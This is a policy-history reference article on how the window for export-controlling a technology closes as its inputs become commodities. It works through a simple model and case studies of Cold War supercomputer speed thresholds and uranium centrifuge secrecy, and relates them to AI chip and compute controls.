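# How the window for controlling a technology closes as its inputs become commodities

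## What a control window is and what closes it

Governments often try to keep a dangerous technology from an adversary by restricting something it depends on, such as a material, a machine, a component or a body of know-how. This works while the input is scarce and a few identifiable firms make it, but fails once the input is cheap and on sale everywhere, because a refused buyer can go to another seller. The control window is the period before then, when a dangerous use still needs more of the input than people can get outside the controls. Governments have faced this problem with supercomputers, uranium centrifuges, encryption, drones and synthetic DNA, and now face it with the chips, training runs and finished models behind artificial intelligence (AI).

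### Export controls and chokepoints

Governments usually control a technology through export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or know-how abroad. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses, are harder to control. Banning all exports of lasers or navigation equipment would block much legitimate trade, so officials consider the buyer as well as the item. Under the European Union's rules, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, an exporter applying for a licence must tell the authorities who will use the item, in which country and for what, and must keep records for five years. Even an unlisted item needs authorisation if it is intended for use in a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

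Licensing works only where there is a chokepoint, an input or step that a technology needs and that few enough parties supply for a government to restrict it. A large market share does not by itself create one. In January 2020 the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and its own factories met less than a tenth of demand. China then curbed exports to protect its own supply, and American shelves emptied. By the summer masks were plentiful again, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, concludes that China never held a chokepoint, because masks are simple and take little capital to make. On his account, a true chokepoint requires that one country or a group of close allies hold a near-monopoly, that buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term, and that the controlling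 country can hurt its target much more than it hurts itself.

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that a country's power over an input does not fall in proportion to its market share. A country that controls 95 percent of an input leaves its target almost no alternative, while at 85 percent the target has enough of one to hold out. A rival supplier therefore reduces the controlling country's power most when it grows from 1 percent of the market to 10.

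Their subject is coercion, where one government threatens to withhold a good until another changes its policy. When the aim is denial, meaning the buyer never gets the good, the share controlled matters less than the amount left over. Fifteen percent of world output is plenty for a buyer who needs a single machine, but it may be far too little for one who needs a hundred thousand.

Foreign availability is the name for the existence of suppliers outside the controlling countries who can fill the gap. Congress conceded the point in the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, now part of the U.S. Code: controls that one country applies alone to items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-licensing office of the US Commerce Department, has a formal test for it. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*,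 four things must hold:

- the country in question can in fact get the item, by making it or by buying it from a third country;
- the source lies outside the United States;
- the quantity is large enough to make the American control ineffective;
- the quality is comparable.

For a country under controls, "sufficient quantity" means enough to meet its military needs, so a small foreign workshop's output does not count. A finding that the item is available abroad normally ends the national-security control or gets the exporter a licence. The president may override the finding, but must then negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to end that supply.

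### A simple model of the window

The quantity test compares what a use requires with what its would-be users can get elsewhere. Both amounts change over time, and a little arithmetic shows how long the gap between them lasts. The model below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature. It has five symbols:

- R is the requirement: how much of the input the dangerous use needs today.
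- U is the uncontrolled supply: how much a would-be user can get today without passing through the controls.
- g is the yearly rate at which U grows.
- h is the yearly rate at which R shrinks, as people learn to do the same thing with less.
- T is the number of years until U catches up with R.

If both rates hold steady, then after t years the supply is U × e^(gt) and the requirement is R × e^(−ht). The window closes when the two are equal, which gives

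T = ln(R/U) / (g + h)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which appears because both amounts change by a constant proportion each year, as money does under compound interest. A quantity that doubles every two years has a continuous growth rate of about 0.35 per year.

Suppose that a dangerous process needs 800 units of a part and that a determined buyer can obtain 100. The ratio is 8, and ln 8 is about 2.08. If the uncontrolled supply doubles and the requirement halves every two years, g and h are each about 0.35. Then T is 2.08 divided by 0.69, or three years, when supply and requirement meet at about 283 units. If the requirement had stayed at 800, the window would have lasted six years.

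Because the length of the window depends on a logarithm, even large cuts in supply delay a buyer only briefly. Customs officers who cut the buyer's supply in half, from 100 units to 50, gain one extra year. A process that needs ten times as much of the part, 8,000 units, stays out of reach for 6.3 years, compared with three for the original process. Lasting gains have to come from changing the rates. Slowing the growth of the uncontrolled supply so that it doubles every four years would alone extend the original window from three years to four, and would add more time for any process that started further out of reach.

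In practice, R and U don't change at steady rates. R can drop suddenly when a design is published, and U can jump when a new factory opens. U also differs between actors. A state with an industrial budget can gather far more than a small group can, so the window for the same input may close much later for terrorists than for governments. Having enough of the input also doesn't mean having the weapon. Still, analysts have used this comparison in serious work. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of computer export controls in the 1990s, looked at both what military users needed and what no government could effectively control.

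### How an input becomes a commodity

A commodity is a good that many suppliers sell in interchangeable form, so a buyer refused by one can go to another. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the National Academies' review of American export controls at the end of the Cold War, held that an item is controllable only if it has few suppliers, few buyers, and units that inspectors can trace individually or that smugglers cannot easily hide. A commodity meets none of these conditions. When an item has many sellers or many buyers, nobody can keep track of them all, and the odds of an undetected diversion climb quickly.

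The panel admitted that any definition of a commodity would be somewhat arbitrary, but a group of computer specialists working alongside it wrote one. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) counts hardware as a commodity once it meets six of eight conditions, which include cumulative world production of at least a million units, a price under $25,000, a volume of less than a cubic metre, and makers in at least two countries outside the Western export-control group. The subpanel put "high-walls" products at the other extreme. Manufacturers build these by the tens or hundreds, and each carries a serial number and needs the maker's engineers for years after the sale. Some goods fall awkwardly between the two because they sell in small numbers but are too portable to guard.

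An input can travel from the high walls to the open market by four routes, often by several at once.

Its price can fall. The same budget then buys more, which raises U directly, and ordinary customers enter the market, which makes suspicious buyers harder to spot. Civilian demand drives much of this. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* that a large commercial market attracts private investment and brings economies of scale. These also lower costs for a country's own armed forces, so governments have reason to welcome a trend that undermines their controls.

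More suppliers can appear, and how quickly they do depends on what it takes to become one. Mask makers needed months, while a typical rare-earth mining project takes nine years to reach production, by Fishman's figure. Controls can speed this up. Fishman describes a feedback loop in which every use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build alternatives, and Gallagher and colleagues find that past attempts to deny countries a technology spurred them to develop their own. In the model's terms, g is partly a result of the policy, so a government that tightens its rules may reduce U this year but raise g, the rate at which U grows, for the next ten years.

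Buyers who cannot get the best component may also be able to substitute a different one or combine many ordinary ones. Ordinary parts are much harder to control. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, explain that makers of customised parts produce small quantities, distribute them narrowly and face few close substitutes, whereas off-the-shelf parts come in large volumes from many places. Using other parts lowers R for the controlled item, sometimes to zero. But Goodman and colleagues warn that the assembled hardware is "all but useless" without software to coordinate the pieces. Buyers who take this route therefore need more skill.

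That skill can also leak, through published papers, stolen designs, or engineers who change employers. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down, and Gallagher and colleagues treat the difficulty of acquiring it as a real barrier even where materials are easy to get. But once know-how gets out, it is almost impossible to recall. New producers can use it to start up, which raises U, and users can learn from it how to manage with less, which lowers R. The National Academies panel listed many kinds of technical know-how and much software, along with commodities, as things that export controls cannot contain.

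### Delay, prevention and the choice of target

American controls in the early Cold War aimed, in the words of the National Academies panel, to "prevent or delay" improvements in the other side's forces. Preventing those improvements requires a window that never closes, but delaying them requires only one that stays open long enough to justify the controls.

The historical record favours the modest aim. Gallagher and colleagues reviewed efforts since the Cold War to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and found that denial "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states. They judged cooperative schemes, under which countries trade freely but accept agreed safeguards, to have been formally weaker but more durable. The National Academies panel estimated that, on average, the West had been unable to keep a technological lead of more than eight years over the Soviet Union. It therefore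 suggested that most items should come off the control list automatically once they were eight years old.

How long a window lasts also depends on what the policy is trying to stop. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes fixed-capability targets from frontier targets. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to keep a given level of ability from people who would misuse it, such as help for a novice who wants to make a pathogen. A frontier target concerns whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. Toner argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability in AI falls quickly once someone has reached it, so a fixed-capability target gets harder to defend every year. She contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not kept shrinking. In the model, h is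 large for AI and close to zero for the bomb.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the mechanism behind both kinds of target. Over time, a dollar buys more computing work, and better algorithms need less of that work for the same result. This produces an access effect, in which more and more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which any given budget buys a better and better system. The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead even as the capabilities they have already achieved spread to others.

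A window can therefore be shut for one target and open for another, with the same input and the same rules. In the invented example, the uncontrolled supply starts at 100 units and doubles every two years. After three years a buyer can gather 283 units, which is by then enough for the fixed process that first needed 800. Suppose frontier work also needed 800 units at the start, but its requirement doubles every year as the leaders build bigger. After three years it needs 6,400, so the buyer with 283 has fallen further behind and, at those rates, will never catch up. Toner says export controls on AI chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

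A frontier window stays open only while the frontier keeps moving. Pilz and colleagues note that many tasks have a ceiling, beyond which better performance is impossible or of no practical use, and followers catch up as the leaders approach it. Some argue that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders with the newest systems can beat attackers who have last year's. Toner accepts this for some cases and counts it as one part of using the delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The argument is weakest where attack is much easier than defence, which Pilz and colleagues say may be true of biotechnology.

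## Supercomputers: a speed limit overtaken by ordinary machines

For about forty years the United States and its allies kept their fastest computers out of the Soviet bloc. They agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949. *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, described this policy as "effective beyond reasonable expectations" for computers, with few known cases of covert purchase.

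Much of that success was due to the machines themselves. Johnston (1998) notes in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that early supercomputers were large, makers built only a few, and buyers depended on long-term vendor support. A smuggled machine was therefore hard to hide and hard to run.

How much the controls held the Soviet Union back is less certain. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a recent reassessment of CoCom, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work. He thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The article gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the foreign technology it did obtain.

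### From a list of machines to a speed limit

The blanket approach ended because factories in many countries were making personal computers by the million. In January 1985 the US Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them, such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials now needed a way to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, had agreed in 1984 to control about ten machines by name. In mid-1991 they replaced the list with a control threshold, a measured level above which a rule applies. Today's limits on AI chips and large training runs also use thresholds.

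Speed was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, an estimate based only on a machine's hardware and adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. Any computer at 195 MTOPS or more counted as a supercomputer. In the same year, according to Johnston, CoCom judged that the best computers available outside its member countries reached 26 MTOPS.

Desktop machines soon exceeded the limit. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise it because her company was now building such workstations.

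Sources disagree about what he did. Johnston writes that the administration raised the definition to 2,000 MTOPS in the autumn of 1993. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) says that Japan protested and would agree to no more than 1,500. The Stanford study shows that 2,000 was the American proposal and that the Commerce Department wrote 1,500 into its rules in February 1994. The reason for the lower figure remains open, because Johnston credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, though both explanations could be true.

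### The Stanford study of 1995

The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned *Building on the Basics* to find a threshold they could defend. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart began with three premises on which any such control depends. First, some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved well, or at all, without high-performance computers. Second, some countries of concern have the scientists and the military capacity to pursue those problems. Third, the computers have features that make control possible. Controls serve no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and they cannot work if the third is false.

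A workable threshold has to lie between two levels. The lower one is the lower bound of controllability, the performance below which computers spread whatever the rules say. To find it, the team looked at six features of the machines on sale:

- **Size.** A small computer is easy to move and needs no special cooling or power supply.
- **Age.** Owners replace machines within a few years, and the maker may lose track of a computer once somebody resells it.
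- **Scalability.** If a customer can add processors without the maker's help, a machine sold below the threshold can end up above it.
- **Number in the field.** Makers can follow a dozen units. Companies put the point at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 units to several thousand.
- **Sales channels.** When dealers and resellers handle the goods, no single company sees the whole path from factory to user.
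- **Entry price.** Below about half a million dollars, university and corporate departments can buy from their own budgets, so the market is much larger.

The team worried most about scalability. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of one server for $128,000 and the full eighteen-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small, unrestricted configuration, switch it off, add processor boards and restart it. Silicon Graphics and Cray, which sold a similar machine, were confident that they knew where nearly every cabinet was, but they could not know how many processors each one contained.

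The team assumed that such a machine becomes uncontrollable about two years after its maker first ships it, once many units are in use and a second-hand market has formed. They could therefore estimate the lower bound for 1997 from products just coming onto the market in 1995. They put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

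The upper level comes from the military uses that the policy is meant to deny. The team reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed the people who worked on a small fraction of them. They asked each person for the least powerful computer that would suffice. The engineers were not used to this question because they always wanted a faster machine. One group of research and design tasks, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, at 10,000 and above, included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts from existing test data.

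The team advised setting the threshold either close to the lower bound or at about 7,000, just under the first group, depending on how cautious the government wanted to be. They saw little reason to go higher, because a limit between 7,000 and 10,000 would give up control of much of the first group, and the harm to security would probably outweigh the commercial gain.

Many applications already needed less computing power than the lower bound. Most of the research and testing applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. A country could design its first nuclear weapon with computers on open sale, and codebreakers could link ordinary workstations. Governments had traditionally given these two uses as the reasons for the controls, but the study concluded that neither could justify them any longer.

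### How long the window had left

These figures fit the formula from the previous section, T = ln(R/U) / (g + h). R is now the speed that a military task needs and U is the lower bound of controllability, the fastest machine that a determined buyer can get anyway. Take U as 4,500 in mid-1995, the middle of the study's range, and let it reach 16,000 at the end of 1999, four and a half years later. Then

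g = ln(16,000/4,500) / 4.5 ≈ 0.28 per year

which means that the uncontrolled speed doubles about every two and a half years. If the requirements stay fixed, h is zero, and the two windows are

T = ln(7,000/4,500) / 0.28 ≈ 1.6 years

T = ln(10,000/4,500) / 0.28 ≈ 2.8 years

The window for controlling computers at 7,000 MTOPS therefore closes in early 1997, and the window at 10,000 MTOPS closes in the spring of 1998. The study's own year-by-year estimate of 7,600 MTOPS for 1997 is consistent with the earlier date.

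The windows probably closed earlier than these dates. The study observes that the computing a given task requires tends to fall as algorithms and software improve, but it gives no rate. If requirements had fallen by a tenth each year, the windows would have closed in late summer 1996 and summer 1997. A government that took two years to negotiate a new threshold could use up most of the window, so the team wanted a review at least every twelve months.

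The United States could still hope to keep others from the best computers of the day, even as it lost the power to deny them any particular level of speed. In June 1995 at least 250 of the world's 500 most powerful installations were above the lower bound. The team expected the bound to keep pace with the middle of that list for at least two years, which would leave the upper half out of reach. Very large machines still cost more than $10 million, sold at most in the tens, and needed the maker's experts to install and run them.

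### Four tiers and a reaction in Congress

President Clinton announced new export rules in October 1995 that took effect the following January and divided the world into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and other close allies, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered fifty countries, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. Sales to military buyers there needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS, and sales to civilian buyers only above 7,000. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, faced a virtual embargo.

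The government also made exporters responsible for deciding whether a customer was civilian or military. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, shows that the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997.

In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained computers from Silicon Graphics. Johnston reports that the machines ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for a military buyer, and that the company said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science. Its chief executive admitted serious errors of judgement. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine over seventeen computers that went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.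 A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems machine without a licence, and it was later found at a military research institute in Changsha, China.

Congress reacted in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any reviewing department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials also had to visit every such machine after delivery. The Commerce Department put the law into force in February 1998.

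The visits achieved less than the law intended. An inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building but could rarely tell what it was calculating. China allowed no visits until it signed an agreement in 1998. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the backlog at about 700 inspections by January 2002, including some for computers no longer advanced enough to be worth controlling.

### GAO's objection to the evidence

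GAO also criticized the study behind the new thresholds, saying that Goodman and his colleagues had called computers uncontrollable "without empirical evidence or analysis". They had said that the costs of tracking machines were no longer tolerable, but had never calculated them. Their range for when tracking fails, from 200 units to several thousand, was too vague to test. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer beyond the limit, and the agencies produced none.

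The second charge was that the study had looked only at American uses of fast computers, although its sponsors had asked it to examine what Russia, China or anyone else could do with them.

In response to the second charge, Goodman said that the US government did not systematically collect such information, so nobody could have made the assessment, and that the study itself had recommended gathering better data. GAO records no answer from the authors to the first charge, but the Commerce Department defended the conclusion, arguing that tens of thousands of machines, or even millions, were in use around the world and that foreign availability was an outdated test. GAO asked for supporting documents and received none.

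GAO's own export figures supply some of the missing evidence. American companies exported 301 high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 3,330 in fiscal year 1997, even though the later count had a higher minimum speed. At that pace, the number in use was rising well into the range where makers said they lose track of their machines. But the growth was mostly in slower machines. Of the 3,967 exported between January 1996 and September 1997, only 329 ran above 7,000 MTOPS. The figures support the study's claim about computers of 2,000 to 5,000 MTOPS but do not prove its claim about 7,000.

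GAO found that American firms competed mainly with each other abroad, that the few Japanese and European suppliers worked under similar controls, and that the best confirmed Chinese machine reached about 2,500 MTOPS. The window for control was still open by the formal test of foreign availability, but the Stanford team thought it was closing because American companies sold so many small, upgradable machines through so many dealers.

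A different rule could have slowed that, because the lower bound depended partly on how the government chose to measure a computer's speed. In a 1998 follow-up paper, members of the Stanford team discussed licensing each computer at the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, rather than its speed when sold. GAO pointed out that this would make many supposedly uncontrollable machines controllable again.

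The Indian case shows a drawback of refusing a sale. In 1990 Cray, the leading American supercomputer maker, applied to export a supercomputer to India, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then Indian engineers had built their own parallel machine, the Param, from processors sold on the open market. Johnston records two readings of the case, which can both be true. Exporters called it a total failure, because Cray lost the sale and gained a competitor. Supporters of the controls answered that the wait had delayed nuclear weapons work and that India could find no equivalent machine to buy.

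### The thresholds chase the market

From 1999 the administration raised the limits repeatedly. The table combines figures from the Stanford study, GAO and McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | 195 | US–Japan definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (military buyers: 2,000) |
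| July 1999, announced | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (military buyers: 6,500) |
| February 2000, announced | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001, announced | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

From 2002 an exporter could sell a machine of up to 190,000 MTOPS to tier 3 under a formal exception to the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) dates a rise from 28,000 to 190,000 to December 2003, but it refers to a different rule from the one in the last line. From that month the exporter needed neither a licence nor an exception, unless the machine was going to an embargoed or sanctioned country.

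Between January 1996 and March 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every fifteen months. Its growth rate of 0.54 a year was nearly twice the 0.28 implied by the Stanford forecast. Part of the difference arose because the White House used a looser test. The Stanford team waited two years after a machine's first shipment before calling it uncontrollable, while the White House in 2000 considered what manufacturers expected to produce within the next six months. It set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

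Ordinary computers were also getting much faster. In 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson note, most new desktop machines rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, speeds that had distinguished sensitive military work nine years earlier.

### Clusters, and a measure that stopped working

The limits applied to individual machines, but a buyer could link many permitted ones into a cluster. The Stanford team knew this in 1995 and deliberately left clusters out of the lower bound. The networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse, in both bandwidth and delay, than the connections inside an integrated parallel computer. Clusters therefore worked well for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as analysing many separate images, but badly for weather models, where every processor repeatedly needs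 results from the others.

Five years later, clusters had made the limit look arbitrary. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the threshold for Russia and China was 28,000. A technical committee advising the Commerce Department had reported the figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had confirmed it in February 2000. But the president's reports to Congress that year, which had to justify the new thresholds, did not mention the figure. GAO now called the whole control system ineffective, although two years earlier it had found it unproved that the technology was uncontrollable.

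A cluster rated at 70,000 could not do everything a single machine with the same rating could. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters are harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff must schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The Stanford team had estimated that clusters or networks could handle, at some level of adequacy, about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes it examined. Clusters were much less useful aboard aircraft, where space and power are short and vibration can break connections. The window for control had largely closed for laboratory research but was still open for some computers carried into battle.

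CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the full follow-up study from the same Stanford centre, had similarly concluded in 1998 that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The study also found that it was becoming hard to identify a very important application that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively and that hardware controls could severely delay.

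Clusters also exposed the weakness of MTOPS as a measure. The formula was based on processor speed, which was a reasonable guide to what a computer could do when supercomputers resembled one another. But the formula took little account of how quickly data moved between processors or in and out of memory, and there was no approved method for rating a cluster. A group of officials, industry representatives and academics that met in December 1997 found that delivered performance already differed from the calculated figure by a factor of two, and expected the gap to grow. Two computers equally useful to a weapons designer could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit.

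The Commerce Department's advisers examined three alternative formulas, but GAO found that none would stop a buyer from combining uncontrolled parts into a cluster. Even so, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that replaced CoCom in 1996 and gives members no veto over one another's sales, adopted a new measure in December 2005. It counts additions and multiplications on long numbers, in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second).

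The old unit, MTOPS, was hard to remove from American law. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on high-performance computers, but he kept them because the 1997 act required it. Five years later, McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that the government might need Congress's approval to adopt the new measure, because the act still set its reporting rules in MTOPS.

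## Uranium centrifuges: secrecy, leaks and rising industrial skill

Governments lost control of fast computers because the machines on sale kept getting faster, whereas the basic uranium centrifuge has changed little since about 1960. Only a few laboratories could build one then, but industry elsewhere has improved so much that most countries may now be able to. In the model's terms, the requirement R stayed about the same while U, here a country's own engineering skill, grew until it was enough.

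### A plant that is easy to hide

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. Nearly all the rest is uranium-235, the lighter form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, slightly for most reactor fuel and greatly for a bomb. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. One machine enriches the gas only a little, so a plant links many of them in a cascade. The same plant can serve a power station or a weapons programme.

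The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, tried centrifuges but dropped them because the trial models kept breaking down. It relied instead on gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous plants. The one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the two methods in a 2014 passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). He wrote that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

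Officials saw the danger early. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1960 study by Union Carbide, the contractor that managed Oak Ridge's laboratory. The company estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for gaseous diffusion. It expected a small centrifuge plant to be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country.

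The Soviet Union had already proved them right. It opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957 and more in the following years. American intelligence agencies were watching the Soviet weapons programme closely, yet they routinely judged that it had no centrifuges, as Kemp recounts in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014).

### From a refused sale to a secrecy agreement

The first attempt to control centrifuge technology concerned a proposed sale to Brazil. In 1954 Brazil's National Research Council secretly sent chemists to West Germany to learn from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for the wartime German nuclear project. Brazil also applied openly to buy three small centrifuges from a German firm. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, so the occupying powers had to approve the sale.

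*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), a history based on declassified American records, shows that these machines would have needed many years to make enough material for a bomb. The State Department still considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the Allied board refused it that November. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, after the occupation had ended. By 1960 a State Department expert was calling them "slightly obsolete".

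In the meantime, a better centrifuge had reached the West. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom the Soviet Union had taken prisoner, had helped Soviet engineers solve centrifuge problems that the Manhattan Project had not. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) questioned him in 1957 and then hired him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. His results alarmed AEC officials, who told the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense Departments in February 1960 that about twenty countries could master the technology.

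West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge programme the AEC knew of, and it was unclassified. American secrecy would achieve little while German and Dutch researchers worked in the open, so in July 1960 an American team went to Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for common rules.

West Germany had the most to lose, because it had promised not to make nuclear weapons and its neighbours might see secret nuclear research as a breach of that promise. Its law also prevented it from classifying work that the British or Dutch left unclassified. German officials nonetheless agreed, "somewhat to our surprise", as one American reported. Someone then leaked the talks to a trade newsletter, which infuriated the Germans, but they still announced their decision in October. The Dutch followed in early 1961. The four governments now had an informal understanding to keep new centrifuge work secret, which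 Burr calls a gentlemen's agreement and which was still in effect in 2015.

Nobody involved expected the secret to last. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, thought controls were worth trying but could "hold the line" only "for a while". British experts believed that someone could already use published work to build an inefficient plant and make bomb material. The Americans replied that the practical know-how had not come out and that restricting it might be the key, a point Jacob Kistemaker, the leader of the Dutch programme, had made to them earlier on the trip. Gallagher and colleagues treat this tacit knowledge as a real barrier.

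The four governments guarded centrifuge information closely. Burr notes that in late 1966 only 495 Americans held clearances for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But according to Kemp's chapter, the AEC had released reports on Zippe's work to the public before the agreement, partly because it doubted the machine's potential. Within a decade nine countries had successful programmes.

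American policy also gave other countries a reason to want centrifuges. Washington tried to slow the spread of plutonium, the other main bomb material, by promoting power reactors poorly suited to making it. Those reactors ran on enriched uranium, which in the 1950s and 1960s a country could in practice buy only from a major nuclear power. In 1973 the United States feared a shortage and briefly stopped taking orders. This strengthened the case for enriching uranium at home among governments that already disliked depending on the United States. It was an early instance of the feedback loop that Fishman describes.

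### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up together. In 1975 he stole design information and supplier details to help Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan then bought dual-use equipment from several countries and built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies tried to stop or slow this, but the National Security Archive calls their effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first.

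Khan's organisation later became a supplier, selling equipment and designs to Iran in the 1980s and 1990s and a complete enrichment plant in kit form to Libya in 1997. It also made offers to Iraq and Syria. The former Pakistani ruler Pervez Musharraf alleged in his autobiography, which the Washington Institute cites, that Khan also sent centrifuges to North Korea in the late 1990s. Engineers from Canada and several European countries helped with the Pakistani programme and many of the later transfers. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every member state to adopt export controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction.

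Kemp thinks people often exaggerate how much difference Khan made. He points out that China, Pakistan, India, Iran, South Africa and Brazil all had centrifuge programmes before they received foreign help. Khan's stolen drawings were incomplete and showed a complicated machine, so they probably slowed Pakistan down. In Kemp's view, only Iraq and South Africa received sound, timely help, and they got it from experienced German engineers.

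By contrast, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the illicit trade, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea concentrated on foreign procurement because they could not make centrifuges on their own. Their purchases don't prove they lacked the ability, since a government in a hurry may buy what it could eventually make. But no one can test Kemp's belief that Pakistan would have done as well alone, either.

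### Kemp's twenty countries

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues more broadly that centrifuges would have spread without a black market. He maintains that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance. He bases this on the histories of twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies.

His chapter in Sokolski's volume gives the counts. Of the twenty countries that acquired centrifuges, seventeen began with small, simple machines, and fourteen of the twenty brought theirs to a level suitable for making weapons without foreign help. (Accounts of his work differ slightly. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives thirteen unaided countries, and Kemp himself spoke of twenty-one programmes in an interview, MIT News' *3 Questions*.)

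Groups of ten to twenty engineers built prototypes in one to two years. The American and British programmes of 1960 each had at most fifteen technical staff, with essentially no relevant experience, and each had a design ready for mass production in about fifteen months. The slowest unaided programme, Australia's, started with three people, never employed more than six and took almost six years. All the programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11.

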